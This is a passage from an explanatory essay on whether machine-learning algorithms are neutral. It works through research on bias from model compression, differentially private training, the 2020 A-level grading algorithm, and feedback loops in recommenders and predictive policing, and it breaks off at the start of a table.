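(gap between the groups' errors with one shared model) / (gap with separate models)

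Suppose separate models have average errors of 2 for one group and 3 for the other, while a shared model has errors of 2 and 5. The shared model widens the gap between the groups from 1 to 3, a ratio of 3. Subramonian and colleagues derive this ratio for ridge regression, a method that fits a linear formula and penalises large parameters. They find that it can exceed 1 when the two groups are equally large. One reason is that the shared formula is a compromise between the different formulas the groups need, and the group whose features vary more has more influence on it.

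Subramonian and colleagues calculate that there may be a best penalty or a best time to stop training for avoiding amplification, and that some gaps between groups remain however large the model is. Tests on artificial and partly artificial data agree with these results. But the results concern linear models, and the researchers warn that some of the mechanisms could differ in ordinary neural networks.

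Nobody can yet calculate from a dataset and a training recipe how biased a large network will be. *Position* (2026), an essay calling for a science of how models change during training, argues that research on bias is still largely diagnostic. Developers measure the bias after training and then try different corrections.

### Compression

In a 2021 paper, the computer scientist Sara Hooker uses such findings to argue against blaming the data. She calls it a "surprisingly sticky belief" that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset. She argues that every choice of architecture, loss function or training settings will "express a preference for final model behavior", a phrase that Stinson quotes. Her examples are techniques that engineers adopt for reasons unrelated to fairness.

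Compression, which makes a network small enough to run on a phone, can add bias even when the data stay fixed. A common form is pruning, in which the algorithm gradually removes the parameters closest to zero. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained networks to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training set and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the parameters lowered overall accuracy only from 94.73% to 93.39%. But false positives, in which the network calls someone blond who is not, rose by 49.54% among men and 6.32% among women. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression preserves overall performance by making the network worse on rare cases.

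That contrast is real, but it makes the conclusion look somewhat stronger than it is, because the percentages are relative to very different starting points. Compressing the network raised the false positive rate from 0.93% to about 1.4% among men and from 4.12% to about 4.4% among women. False negatives rose more among women, in both percentage points and relative terms. The full network missed 19.09% of blond women and the compressed one about 27%, while for blond men the figure went from 62.65% to about 68%. The overall error rates for men and women both rose by about a quarter.

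The results for age are clearer. Compression raised errors by 20.64% for young people, 35.84% for older people, and almost 50% for older men. It therefore affects some groups more than others, which a developer who checked only overall accuracy would miss, but the rarest group does not always see the largest increase in errors.

### Privacy

Another of Hooker's examples is differential privacy, a guarantee that no single person's record has much influence on the finished model. It protects people from anyone trying to work out from the model whose data it was trained on. The usual method modifies gradient descent. For each training example, the algorithm computes the gradient, which is the change in the parameters that the example would produce, and shortens it if it exceeds a fixed length, a step called clipping. The algorithm then adds random noise to the total.

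In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) tested differentially private training on handwritten digits. They cut the number of 8s in the training data from 5,851 to 500 and left the other digits alone. A model trained the ordinary way still recognised 97% of the 8s, compared with 99% of the 2s. The privately trained model recognised 98% of the 2s but only 77% of the 8s.

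This happens because a network's gradients are large for cases it has not yet learned. Early in ordinary training, the gradients had an average length of about 12 for the 8s and less than 3 for the common digits. Clipping to a maximum length of 1 shortens a gradient of length 3 by two thirds and one of length 12 by eleven twelfths. The added noise then obscures much of what is left. With either clipping or noise alone, accuracy on the 8s was 93%, so most of the loss came from combining them. Training for longer did not close the gap.

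The same thing happened with data about people. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained a program to guess sex from 29,500 lighter-skinned faces and 500 darker-skinned ones, and private training reduced its accuracy more on the darker-skinned faces. Private training also made a program that judged whether tweets were positive or negative lose more accuracy on tweets in African-American English, which were also rare in its training data.

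A later paper, *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy* (2020), reports an even larger gap in one experiment, where accuracy fell by 7 percentage points on common classes and 68 on a rare one. But on two datasets of personal records, the minority did not always lose more accuracy than the majority.

Berrada, De and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification*, began with a network already trained on 14 million general images and used private training only to adapt it to chest X-rays. The network scored 89.2% with private training and 90.0% without it, on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. On a second set of X-rays, they compared patients by combinations of age, sex and race, and found that the gaps between groups were on average no larger with private training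 than without it.

The uneven loss thus results from particular ways of training for privacy. This weakens the warning about privacy itself, but it supports Hooker's broader claim that developers' technical choices matter. However, Berrada and colleagues changed several things at once, including adding millions of public images, so the extra data explain some of the improvement.

### Length of training and Hooker's practical argument

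Hooker also names training length as a choice that affects under-represented groups. If a network learns common patterns first, stopping early should hurt people who don't fit them. *Bias in Pruned Vision Models* (2023) used long training runs for its face-recognition experiments because these gave both higher accuracy and less bias. Longer training is not always better, given the small late rise that Hall and colleagues saw and the private training that never caught up on the 8s. But a company that stops training early to save money may serve some groups worse than others.

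Hooker has a practical reason for looking beyond the data. *Bias in the Machine*, a paper on AI ethics, summarises her case that repairing a dataset requires knowing in advance which personal characteristics will lead to harm and having complete, reliable labels for them. Developers rarely have either. This is a good point, but changing the design doesn't always avoid the problem, because Hall and colleagues admit that choosing a network for low amplification also requires knowing who belongs to which group.

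### The 2020 A-level grades

A skew can also come from the structure of a model. Stinson's example is the grading of A-levels, the British school-leaving exams, in 2020. In a normal year, universities offer places based on mock exams that teachers grade, and withdraw the offers if the final results fall short. Teachers' grades tend to be slightly higher than the final ones. When the final exams were cancelled because of the pandemic, the authorities used an algorithm to make the teachers' grades consistent with previous years.

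The adjustments left students at fee-paying schools with higher grades on average, and students at state schools in poor neighbourhoods with lower ones. Some students went from an A\*, the top grade, to a C and lost places at leading universities. Stinson thinks the main fault was giving too much weight to a school's past results. If no one at a school had ever received an A\*, the model could not award one there. If a tenth of a school's students had failed in the past, the bottom tenth failed this time, whatever work they had done.

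Stinson argues that the fault arose in model building, not in the training data, because the model applied a school's exam record to individuals in such detail. The data included every school's past exam results, and she considers exam results less biased than teachers' grades, though imperfect. She also thinks it reasonable to correct teachers' grades by a school's record.

If each student at a school has a 2% chance of an A\*, the chance that none of 60 students receives one is 0.98 to the power of 60, or about 30%. An accurate record will therefore often contain no A\* even though the school's students could earn one. The model treated a grade missing from a school's record as impossible at that school. This is an inductive bias, and it disadvantaged strong students at schools with weak results.

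The example is limited evidence about learning algorithms. People presumably decided to tie grades so closely to schools' records, so one could call this a design flaw rather than a result of learning. The model also did not amplify differences between schools the way Zhao and colleagues' model amplified the difference between male and female cooks. Giving each school its previous spread of grades reproduces the inequality in the record without adding to it. The unfairness Stinson describes is between individuals, since two students who had done equally good work could receive different grades because of what earlier students at their schools had achieved.

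### Are unequal group sizes a fault in the data?

LeCun's defenders could reply that the bias in most of these cases came from the data, because the programs did badly on groups that were rare in it. If half the cooks had been men, they could argue, nothing in the data would have led the program to favor "woman", and clipping would hardly have mattered if there had been as many 8s as 2s.

This is partly right, since changing the algorithm can't supply the information that a group with few records lacks. The digits experiment gives a rough idea of how much such a shortage explains. Ordinary training left a gap of 2 percentage points between 8s and 2s, some or all of which may be due to the shortage of 8s. Private training on the same images left a gap of 21 points. The shortage was the same in both runs, so it can't by itself explain the other 19 points.

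But a group's being small is different from its being under-represented. If women really are 67% of cooks, then a sample with 67% women is accurate, and it would be statistically biased if it contained anything else. The same goes for the ten homes at kilometre 14. Someone who calls such data biased has stopped using "biased" to mean that the data misstate the population, and is now using it to mean that the data lead to an unequal result under a certain learning rule. In that sense the bias belongs to the combination of data and rule, and it is arbitrary to blame only the data. (The digits are a different matter, since Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov removed the 8s on purpose.)

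Groups of equal size can still get unequal results. If the small group had 90 homes at kilometre 14 instead of 10 homes, the standard method would put the second clinic at about kilometre 12.7. The average squared distance would be 1.8 for that group and 3.6 for the other, so the other group would now be at a disadvantage. Subramonian and colleagues also calculate that amplification can occur with groups of equal size.

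Equalising the numbers can still be sensible. If a developer added photographs of male cooks until there were as many men as women, the program would no longer gain accuracy by always answering "woman". The training set would then misrepresent who cooks, and the developer would have introduced that error deliberately to offset the bias that the learning rule produces from accurate data.

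## How does a recommender bias the data it learns from?

A recommender helps produce the data it learns from, unlike the cases so far, in which somebody collected the data before learning began. People can only rate or click on what they come across, and much of that is what the system showed them. Stinson bases her argument against neutrality on this process because it can skew the data even if the first batch was sound and every user answers honestly.

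*Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2020) describes the process as a loop. The model picks items to show to users. Users click on, rate or ignore them, and the system records what they do. The learning algorithm then fits a new model to these records, and the new model picks the next items. An item that the model leaves out gets no responses, so the records can't show that leaving it out was a mistake.

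The social network X published the code for its main feed in January 2026. According to CGTN's *X open-sources feed algorithm, with AI-driven scoring at its core* (2026), a model scores posts by predicting from a user's past behaviour how that user will react, and the feed shows the highest-scoring posts. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* quotes the documentation as saying that X had eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature". LeCun's argument from history implies that the main source of bias should then be the data. These data are users' likes, replies and shares, many of them reactions to posts that an earlier version of the feed had selected, so the feed itself helped shape the data.

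### Recommending what similar people liked

Stinson's main example is collaborative filtering, which recommends to a user what people with similar records liked. It needs no information about the items themselves. Suppose three people have rated some films:

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 | Film 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | liked | disliked | liked | – | – |
| Ben | liked | disliked | – | – | – |
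| Cleo | disliked | liked | disliked | liked | – |

Ben agrees with Ana about both films he has rated, so the system recommends film 3 to him. If he watches it, film 3 gets another rating. The only person who liked film 4 has the opposite taste to Ben's, so the system doesn't recommend it to him and gets no data on whether he would have liked it. Nobody has rated film 5, so the system can't recommend it to anyone.

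A real system has millions of rows and columns, and nearly all the cells are empty. It has to predict the missing ratings. The usual methods assume that ratings are missing at random, meaning that whether a rating is absent has nothing to do with what it would have been. If so, the developer can ignore the gaps and train the system on the ratings that exist.

Ratings are misleading when people's opinion of an item affects whether they rate it. Suppose that 20 of a song's 100 listeners love it and 80 are indifferent. If 90% of the first group and 40% of the second rate it, the system receives 18 ratings from people who love the song and 32 from people who don't. These ratings would suggest that 36% of listeners love the song, when the true figure is 20%.

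Marlin, Zemel and colleagues (2012), in *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption*, tested the assumption on users of LaunchCast, Yahoo's internet radio service. For three weeks in 2006, they asked listeners to rate ten songs each, drawn at random from a list of 1,000. They compared the answers of 5,400 listeners with the ratings the same people had given in ordinary use. Ratings of four or five stars were far rarer for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song both ways, and the two ratings agreed quite well, so the listeners had not simply become stricter.

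About 65% of the listeners said that their opinion of a song affected whether they rated it. That is probably only part of the explanation, because LaunchCast also used people's ratings to decide what to play them, which gave them more opportunities to rate songs they were likely to enjoy. Chen and colleagues reserve the term "selection bias" for the effect of users choosing what to rate, and use "exposure bias" for the effects of what users get to see, which depends partly on the system. In the ordinary statistical sense, both are selection bias.

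The usual tests are bad at detecting this problem. Developers check a model on held-back ratings, but those ratings came from the same skewed process, so a model can do well on them and still be wrong about the songs people never chose to rate. Marlin and colleagues trained their models on the ratings people had chosen to give, but tested them on ratings of the randomly selected songs. Predictions improved significantly when a model included even a simple account of why ratings were missing.

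### Four effects of collaborative filtering

Film 5 ran into the cold-start problem. A new item has no ratings, so a system that relies only on ratings can't recommend it, and without recommendations it has trouble getting ratings. Stinson notes that this problem is worst for collaborative filtering. A system that also used the film's genre or director would have some basis for recommending it.

Popularity bias is recommending popular items more often than users' own preferences warrant. Suppose a system uses the ratings of the 20 viewers most similar to Ben, and a film qualifies for recommendation only if at least three of them have rated it. If 30% of all viewers have rated one film and 2% have rated another, and these 20 are as likely as other viewers to have rated each film, the first film has about a 96% chance of qualifying and the second has less than a 1% chance, even if everyone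 who sees either film likes it. Each recommendation can bring the first film more ratings, which make it still more likely to qualify next time.

Over-specialization is recommending too much of what a user's record already contains. Stinson's example is someone who watches a season of *RuPaul's Drag Race* on Netflix and then gets recommendations for many LGBTQ titles that have nothing else in common with what they normally watch. If the person likes a few of these, the record grows more one-sided, and the system learns little about the rest of their taste.

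Homogenization is a decline over time in the variety of items that users as a whole are shown or consume. Stinson argues that the cold-start problem and popularity bias contribute to it because they steer people towards items that are already well known. Over-specialization doesn't necessarily contribute to it. If one viewer gets only horror films and another only musicals, each has a narrow selection, but the two selections don't overlap.

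Some of this concentration can occur before any loop begins. *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders* (2026) took language models trained to predict which product a shopper will want next, and trained them further to choose products that a collaborative filtering model scored highly. In one setting, with beauty products, the number of different products ranked first for at least one user fell from 1,317 to 837. With sports products, it fell from 840 to 169. Overall accuracy for beauty products hardly changed, with the right product in the top ten for 8.43% of users, down from 8.51%. But among users whose next product was in the middle range of popularity, the success rate fell by between 9% and 56%, depending on the setting.

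According to Stinson, the cold-start problem and popularity bias are unwanted side effects of collaborative filtering, a method that looks reasonable. She argues that they harm minorities most.

### Two equally good films

The loop can create a difference between items that are equally good and equally well known. Suppose 60% of viewers would like film A and 60% would like film B. A system shows each film to five people, and four of A's viewers like it, but only two of B's do. From then on, the system always shows A because it has the higher score. Two such films will have different scores after five showings each about three times out of four.

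| | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|
| After 5 showings each | 4/5 = 80% | 2/5 = 40% |
| After 100 more showings | about 64/105 = 61% | 2/5 = 40% |
| After 1,000 more showings | about 604/1,005 = 60% | 2/5 = 40% |

At first, A's estimate was 20 points too high and B's was 20 points too low. The system corrected the error about A because it kept showing A. It never corrected the error about B because it stopped showing B. (There is about a 2% chance that a run of bad luck will at some point take A below 40% and give B another showing.)

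The system was neutral in that it applied the same rule to both films, and with different luck A would have been the one stuck at 40%. But it still skewed the data, because its records show a preference for A that viewers don't have.

*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) warns that feedback loops make even small distortions compound. In this example, the distortion lasts but does not grow, because B's estimate is exactly as wrong after a thousand showings as after five.

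Viewers lose nothing here, because A is as good as B. If 70% of them would have liked B, the same unlucky start would leave about ten fewer viewers satisfied in every hundred. The people who made B lose out in both cases.

A more cautious system might start by assuming that about 60% of viewers like a typical film, and give that assumption the weight of ten showings alongside the five real ones. Its first estimates would then be (4 + 6)/15 = 67% for A and (2 + 6)/15 = 53% for B. This reduces the error about B to 7 points. But A's estimate will settle at about 60%, still higher than 53%, so B will probably still not be shown again.

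### Why low estimates last

Nie, Tian and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this result in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*. Their theorem applies to procedures that choose repeatedly among several options and meet two conditions. First, if the procedure would choose an option given its average so far, it would also choose that option if the average were higher and all else were the same. Second, when the procedure does not choose an option, that option's past results do not affect which other option it chooses. Under these conditions, the expected average for every option is at or below its true value. It equals the true value only if the number of times the procedure tries the option does not depend on the option's own results.

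In the smallest case, the system shows A and B once each and then shows the leader once more, with ties going to A. There is a 0.6 chance that A's first viewer likes it. A is then certain to get the extra showing, and its expected average is (1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8. If the first viewer dislikes A, it gets the extra showing only when B's viewer dislikes B too, which has a 0.4 chance. Its expected average is then (0 + 0.6)/2 = 0.3, and otherwise it stays at 0. Altogether:

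expected estimate for A = 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0) = 0.528

The true value is 0.6. The same reasoning gives 0.552 for B. Both estimates are too low on average, although each would have been right on average if the number of showings had been fixed in advance.

People make the same mistake, which psychologists call the hot stove effect. Someone who has one bad experience avoids repeating it, and so does not find out that it was exceptional. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, showed that merely trying an option fewer times after bad results is enough to cause the effect. Suppose an option's results vary around a true average of 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A learner tries it twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. The final average will be −0.14 in expectation, and about 59% of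 learners will end up with an average below zero. This happens because ten more tries shrink an early average of +1 to an expected 1/6, whereas one more try shrinks an early average of −1 only to an expected −2/3.

This makes the two-film example more relevant to real recommenders, which rarely hide an item completely. The problem is limited, though, because the bias disappears in the long run if the learner keeps sampling. Denrell also found that a learner who weighs the evidence by the rules of Bayesian statistics has beliefs that are right on average across many options. Even so, if the true values and the results are both normally distributed, more than half of those beliefs fall below the overall average.

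The two-film example satisfies the missing-at-random assumption, because whether the system records the next viewer's opinion of B depends on what earlier viewers thought of the two films, not on the next viewer's own opinion. The loop can therefore bias simple averages even when the assumption is true. Letting users choose what to rate, as LaunchCast's listeners did, adds a further bias.

### A formula for the loop

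Nasraoui and Shafto (2016), in *Human-Algorithm Interaction Biases in the Big Data Cycle*, expressed the loop as a mixture of two sources of data:

chance that the next item is *x* = (1 − *e*) × *seen*(*x*) + *e* × *q*(*x*)

In this formula, *seen*(*x*) is the chance that the current model would show item *x*, and *q*(*x*) is the chance of getting *x* in a random sample of all items. The number *e*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the data that comes from the random sample. If *e* is 1, the model has no influence on its data, as standard learning theory assumes. If *e* is 0, the model alone determines which items appear in the data.

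Nasraoui and Shafto suppose that a model shows items in proportion to the predicted chance that the user will like them. For three films with predicted chances of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, *seen* is each chance divided by their sum of 1.5, which gives 53%, 40% and 7%. If *e* is 0.1, the third film's chance of being the next item is 0.9 × 0.067 + 0.1 × 0.333, or about 9%. They also consider an extreme system that shows only its top choice. The third film can then appear only through the random sample, so its chance falls to about 3%, or to zero if *e* is zero.

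The framework comes from research on how languages change. In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed chains of people who each learn a language from the previous person. Each learner hears only a sample of the language and fills the gaps from prior expectations. For example, someone who expects regular plurals and never hears an irregular one will pass on the regular form. Griffiths and Kalish proved that if every learner reasons in a Bayesian way, the chain eventually reflects only the learners' expectations, whatever language it started with. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) mentions an experiment by Kalish and others in which people learned a mathematical relationship from one another's examples. Within four generations, they converged on a straight line sloping upwards, whatever relationship they started with.

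Nasraoui and Shafto let each model influence which items produce the next data, a dependency that the language model lacks. They conclude that the chain will tend towards a mixture of the learner's prior expectations and the bias from filtering.

This conclusion is doubtful because real recommenders differ from language learners in two ways. In the formula for moving from one model to the next, the previous model supplies the response to each item, just as a child hears sentences from the previous speaker. In a real recommender, the responses come from users, who have their own tastes. Recommenders also usually keep their old data, while each language learner starts afresh. So there is no reason to expect a recommender to lose all trace of what its users like. Nasraoui and Shafto call their analysis preliminary, and their formula for what gets shown is more useful than their claim about where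 the chain ends.

They also define a "blind spot" as the set of items whose chance of reaching the user is below some threshold. They compare it to confirmation bias, people's tendency to look for evidence that supports their existing beliefs. If a system shows only items it predicts the user will like, the user's responses can reveal that a prediction about one of those items was wrong, but not that the user would have liked an item the system left out.

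### Blind spots of 4% and 75%

Sun, Nasraoui and Shafto (2018) tested these ideas with simulated users in *Iterated Algorithmic Bias in the Interactive Machine Learning Process of Information Filtering*. They published a fuller set of experiments two years later in *Evolution and impact of bias in human and machine learning algorithm interaction*.

The experiments reduced recommendation to a single user who either likes or dislikes each item. In the artificial data, every item was a point on a plane. The liked items formed one cloud of 1,000 points and the disliked items another, with very little overlap. The algorithm usually began with equal numbers of labelled items from both clouds and worked out a boundary between them. It then went through 200 rounds. In each round it selected an item, the simulated user said truthfully whether he liked it, and the algorithm updated its model. The researchers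 ran the whole process 40 times for each of three selection rules:

- Filtering selects items that the model predicts the user will like.
- Active learning selects the items that the model is least sure about.
- Random selection ignores the model.

With active learning and random selection, the boundary approached its true position. With filtering, it moved into the region of items the user liked, so the model classed fewer and fewer items as liked. A likely explanation is that filtering collected mostly typical favourites, far from the boundary, so the algorithm learned from too narrow a range of what the user liked. False labels can't be the reason, because the user's answers were all correct.

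More feedback made this worse, moving the boundary further when the user responded to every item than when he responded to half. With the other two rules, more frequent responses brought the model closer to the truth, as more data normally does.

In these experiments, the researchers counted a liked item as in the blind spot if the model gave it less than a 50% chance of being liked. With filtering, 4% of the liked items in the artificial data were in the blind spot.

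They then used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and chose a user who had rated more than 2,300 films. They treated any rating above 3 out of 5 as a like and described the films to the algorithm only by genre. This time, filtering left 75% of the liked films in the test set in the blind spot.

The two figures probably differ so much because the algorithm had much better information about the artificial items. A point's position almost determines whether the user likes it. The starting model was already right 98.2% of the time, and the true boundary would have been right 98.5%. Few points lie between the clouds, so a small shift in the boundary also affects few of them. Genre is much less informative. Someone can love one crime drama and hate the next, so many predictions will be close to 50%, and a small change in the model can push a large number of liked films below that threshold.

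Neither figure measures how much the loop added. In the artificial data, about 7 of 200 liked items (3.5%) were in the blind spot before the first round, so most of the 4% was there from the start. A model that knows only genres will also have misjudged many films from the beginning. And a real system might still show a film with a predicted chance of 45% if it had little better to offer.

Comparing the rules gives stronger evidence. The researchers repeated the film experiment with seven more users, and filtering enlarged the blind spot for all eight. Active learning shrank it for most of them, while random selection had mixed effects. This is close to the test needed to address the dispute, because only the rule changed while each user's tastes and starting data stayed the same. The evidence about Stinson's main example is indirect, though, because the filter used the films' content rather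 than the ratings of similar people. The researchers left collaborative filtering for future work.

### Is this only biased data?

A defender of neutrality could say that these algorithms handled their data correctly, since two likes out of five is 40%. On this view, the estimate for B was wrong because it came from a small, unlucky sample, so the bias was in the data.

The algorithm biased the data. Stinson writes that collaborative filtering "creates a selection bias in ratings across items". The first five viewers of each film were a fair sample, so estimates based on them would be right on average. The skew became permanent when the system used those estimates to decide which film to show next. If it had kept showing the films in turn, the same viewers would have produced data in which A and B were about equally popular.

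A restaurant critic who returns only to places where his first meal was good will be too harsh on any restaurant that had a bad night when he first came. Even if his notes on each meal are accurate, the way he chooses where to eat biases his judgment.

The loop also doesn't need an existing bias to start from. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a simulated recommender with two groups of users, in which only users who receive a favourable decision stay on the platform. The remaining users become less representative over time. One group was not under-represented at the start, so the loop had no such bias to amplify, and the study calls the biased end state "simply a property of the closed-loop dynamics".

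A more careful objection depends on defining the learning algorithm as only the procedure that turns data into a model. Sun and colleagues used the same procedure throughout. They changed the rule for selecting items, which one could count as part of the surrounding system. On that definition, the recommender is biased even though its learning algorithm is neutral.

This definition is consistent and lets the algorithm count as neutral, but nobody can then tell from the learning step alone whether its answer will be skewed. Averaging, for example, is right on average when the number of showings is fixed, and too low when the number depends on earlier results. The definition also fits badly with how researchers talk. They call active learning a learning method, though it is a rule for choosing which data to ask for. Nie and colleagues represent all the common algorithms for choosing repeatedly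 among options as rules for selecting what to try next. Stinson uses the IEEE's definition of an algorithm as a set of rules for solving a problem, and a recommender's problem is what to show people.

Users' own choices explain some of the skew, but they can't explain all of it. LaunchCast's listeners chose which songs to rate, so some of that skew would exist even on a service that played songs at random. Records from real platforms mix users' choices with the system's, which makes it hard to tell how much of the skew each causes. But in the film experiments, the simulated user rated every item he was given, and filtering still enlarged the blind spot. In the two-film example, the system never offered B after the first five showings, so nobody had the chance to turn it down.

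People also find films in other ways, such as through friends or by searching. This weakens the feedback loop by giving the system some data that its model did not select, although the films people look for are hardly a random sample either.

Calling the result "data bias" matters because the usual remedy, rebalancing the data, doesn't solve the problem here. A balanced set of photographs stays balanced, but a recommender's records change with every round. A developer could correct B's score by paying a hundred people to watch the film. The next film with an unlucky start would still get stuck, unless the developer also changed the rule so that the system sometimes showed films that were not in the lead.

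## Does the feedback loop always make a bias grow?

A feedback loop can make a bias grow, leave it unchanged, or remove it. In the two-film example, the error about film B stayed the same size however long the system ran. In mathematical models and simulations, the outcome depends mostly on whether the new data are more skewed than the data the system already has.

The simplest model is an urn containing one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. Each draw makes its colour more likely next time, much as a recommendation can bring a film more viewers and therefore more recommendations.

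Half the time the first ball is red, which leaves two reds among three balls. The chance of drawing red again is then 2/3, so the chance of two reds in a row is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. Two blacks in a row also have a chance of 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one of each. After two draws, the urn is therefore equally likely to hold one, two or three red balls out of four. The pattern continues, so after 98 draws, when there are 100 balls, every number of reds from 1 to 99 is equally likely. In the long run the share of red settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

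The procedure doesn't favour either colour. If 30% of the balls are red, the next ball has a 30% chance of being red, so on average the share stays the same. Luck moves the share a lot at first but hardly at all later, when each new ball is one among thousands. In about half of a thousand such urns, one colour would make up more than 75% of the balls, but the average across all of them would be about 50% red, so a researcher who looked only at the average might think that nothing was wrong.

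Starting with more balls reduces the effect of luck. With 100 of each colour, the long-run share of red would fall between 43% and 57% about 95% of the time.

### Sending police where police have found crime

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) used urns to analyse software that assigns police patrols using past crime records. Their basic model has two districts and one officer. Each ball in the urn is a recorded crime, and its colour shows the district. Every day the officer draws a ball to decide where to go, puts it back, and adds another of the same colour if he or she finds a crime there. The goal is for each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

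If crime is equally common in both districts, this is the original urn, except that on some days nothing happens. The software may end up sending nearly every patrol to one district, and its records will seem to justify this.

Now suppose the officer would find a crime on 10% of visits to district A and 11% of visits to district B. District B should then get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. Ensign and colleagues prove that B's share of patrols tends to 100% instead. When patrols are evenly split, B supplies 52.4% of the new records. B then gets more patrols, which raises its share of new records further, and its share of patrols keeps rising towards 100%.

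The bias in the two-film system did not keep growing like this, because the system scored each film by the proportion of its viewers who liked it. Showing film A more often gave a better estimate of that proportion but did not raise it. The policing software counts crimes without dividing by the number of visits, so more visits to B raise B's score.

With crime rates this close, though, the shift towards B is very slow. If each district starts with 100 recorded crimes and the counts grow at their average rates, the police will have recorded about 300,000 crimes before B gets twice as many patrols as A. The shift is faster if the crime rates differ more or if old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran a simulation based on two areas of Oakland, California, in which old records gradually dropped out. The area with more crime should have received 56.7% of patrols, but over 1,000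 simulated days its share moved towards 100%.

Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that the officer finds. The chance of discarding a crime equals the share of patrols that go to its district. Suppose 90% of patrols currently go to district A:

| Over 1,000 days | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 900 | 100 |
| Crimes found | 90 | 11 |
| Chance of discarding each one | 90% | 10% |
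| Crimes kept, on average | 9 | 9.9 |

The crimes kept are in the true ratio of 10 to 11, even though the officer found eight times as many in A. In the Oakland simulation, the corrected urn approached the right split. Ensign and colleagues also tried the correction on a version of PredPol, a commercial policing program, by filtering the records it received without changing the program. PredPol's predictions had varied wildly between runs. With the filter, they stayed around the right ratio but were still noisy.

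The correction works only if officers find crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they search people more aggressively in one district, the filter will preserve that skew.

Police records also include crimes that residents report, and these arrive from both districts wherever the officer happens to be. Ensign and colleagues conclude that such reports weaken the runaway effect without removing it entirely. What remains can be small. If reported crimes have the same weight as those the officer finds, their formula gives B a long-run share of 53.6%, about one percentage point too high. (This assumes that residents report crime equally well everywhere, which Ensign and colleagues themselves doubt.)

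The next table shows B's average share of the new records under each of these versions of the model when B already has 50%, 70% or 90% of the old ones.

| Version | B has 50% | B has 70% | B has 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal crime rates | 50% | 70% | 90% |
| Rates of 10% and 11% | 52.4% | 72.0% | 90.8% |
| The same rates, with residents' reports | 52.4% | 59.0% | 65.5% |
| The same rates, with the correction | 52.4% | 52.4% | 52.4% |

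B's share tends to rise when its share of the new records is higher than its share of the old ones, and to fall when it is lower. With equal crime rates the two always match, so only chance changes the share. With rates of 10% and 11%, B's share of the new records is always slightly higher. Residents' reports and the correction both lower an exaggerated share, because they supply or imitate data that don't depend on where the officer went.

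### Models that tag their own training data

Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, proved that in some loops the bias can grow only up to a limit. They considered a model that learns to tag photographs from tags people have put online. Some people then use the model to tag their new photographs. When the developers retrain it, they collect photographs from the internet again, including those the model tagged.

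Suppose a set of photographs shows women working in hospitals. Two thirds are nurses and one third are doctors, but nothing in the photographs distinguishes them. A model that always gives its best guess will tag every woman as a nurse, like the program that labelled every cook a woman, and the next model will learn from data in which nurses are even more common. If the model instead tagged a random two thirds of the photographs as nurses and the rest as doctors, the proportions in the data would stay the same.

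Let δ (delta) be the most that a model's tags can differ in skew from the tags it learned from. In each round, people tag *m* new photographs and the model tags *k*. Taori and Hashimoto show that, however many rounds there are,

total skew added ≤ δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*

A short calculation shows where this comes from. Suppose the data have drifted away from the truth by an amount *b*. People's new tags have no drift, while the model's have a drift of up to *b* + δ. The data stop drifting when the average drift of the new tags equals *b*:

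*b* = (*b* + δ) × *k*/(*m* + *k*)

This gives *b* = δ × *k*/*m*. The model adds another δ when it learns from those data, which brings the total to δ × (*m* + *k*)/*m*. If δ is 2 percentage points, the total can never exceed 4 points when people tag half of the new photographs, or 10 points when they tag a fifth. If they tag none, there is no limit. The proof also requires that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

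In one experiment, half of the images showed dogs and the rest showed nine other things. After 90 rounds in which the model tagged 80% of the new images, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When it tagged half of them, the rise was 0.3 points. Its accuracy improved in both cases because it had ten times as many images by the end. The model was stable even though it gave its best guess for each image. Taori and Hashimoto explain this with other researchers' conjecture that when networks that fit their training data almost perfectly are unsure, they reproduce the proportions in that data.

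The results were very different with imSitu, the collection that includes the photographs of cooks. Taori and Hashimoto looked at activities in which women made up between 60% and 80% of the people shown, or about 70% overall. The first model predicted "woman" 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, this rose to 97% if the model tagged 80% of the new photographs and 95% if it tagged half. The formula doesn't give a useful limit here, because a δ of 20 points gives limits above 100% (170% and 110%). For activities that men dominated, the predictions shifted towards men.

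The loop added only 5 to 7 points of this bias. The other 20 came from the first round of training, before any feedback. However, the loop could have added at most 10 points, because the figure could not exceed 100%.

In the hospital example, a developer could prevent the drift without changing the original data by having the model draw its answers at random in the right proportions instead of giving its best guess. This makes the example relevant to the dispute over neutrality. Taori and Hashimoto found a similar contrast between methods of generating text.

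### Five kinds of loop

The loops described so far all work by changing the training data. A system's decisions can also change other things, including the people it makes decisions about. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) reviews 24 papers and distinguishes five kinds of loop by what the decision changes. It then simulates each kind in a recommender with a single item to recommend to 1,000 users, who are divided into two groups.

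| Loop | What the decision changes | Example | Result of the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
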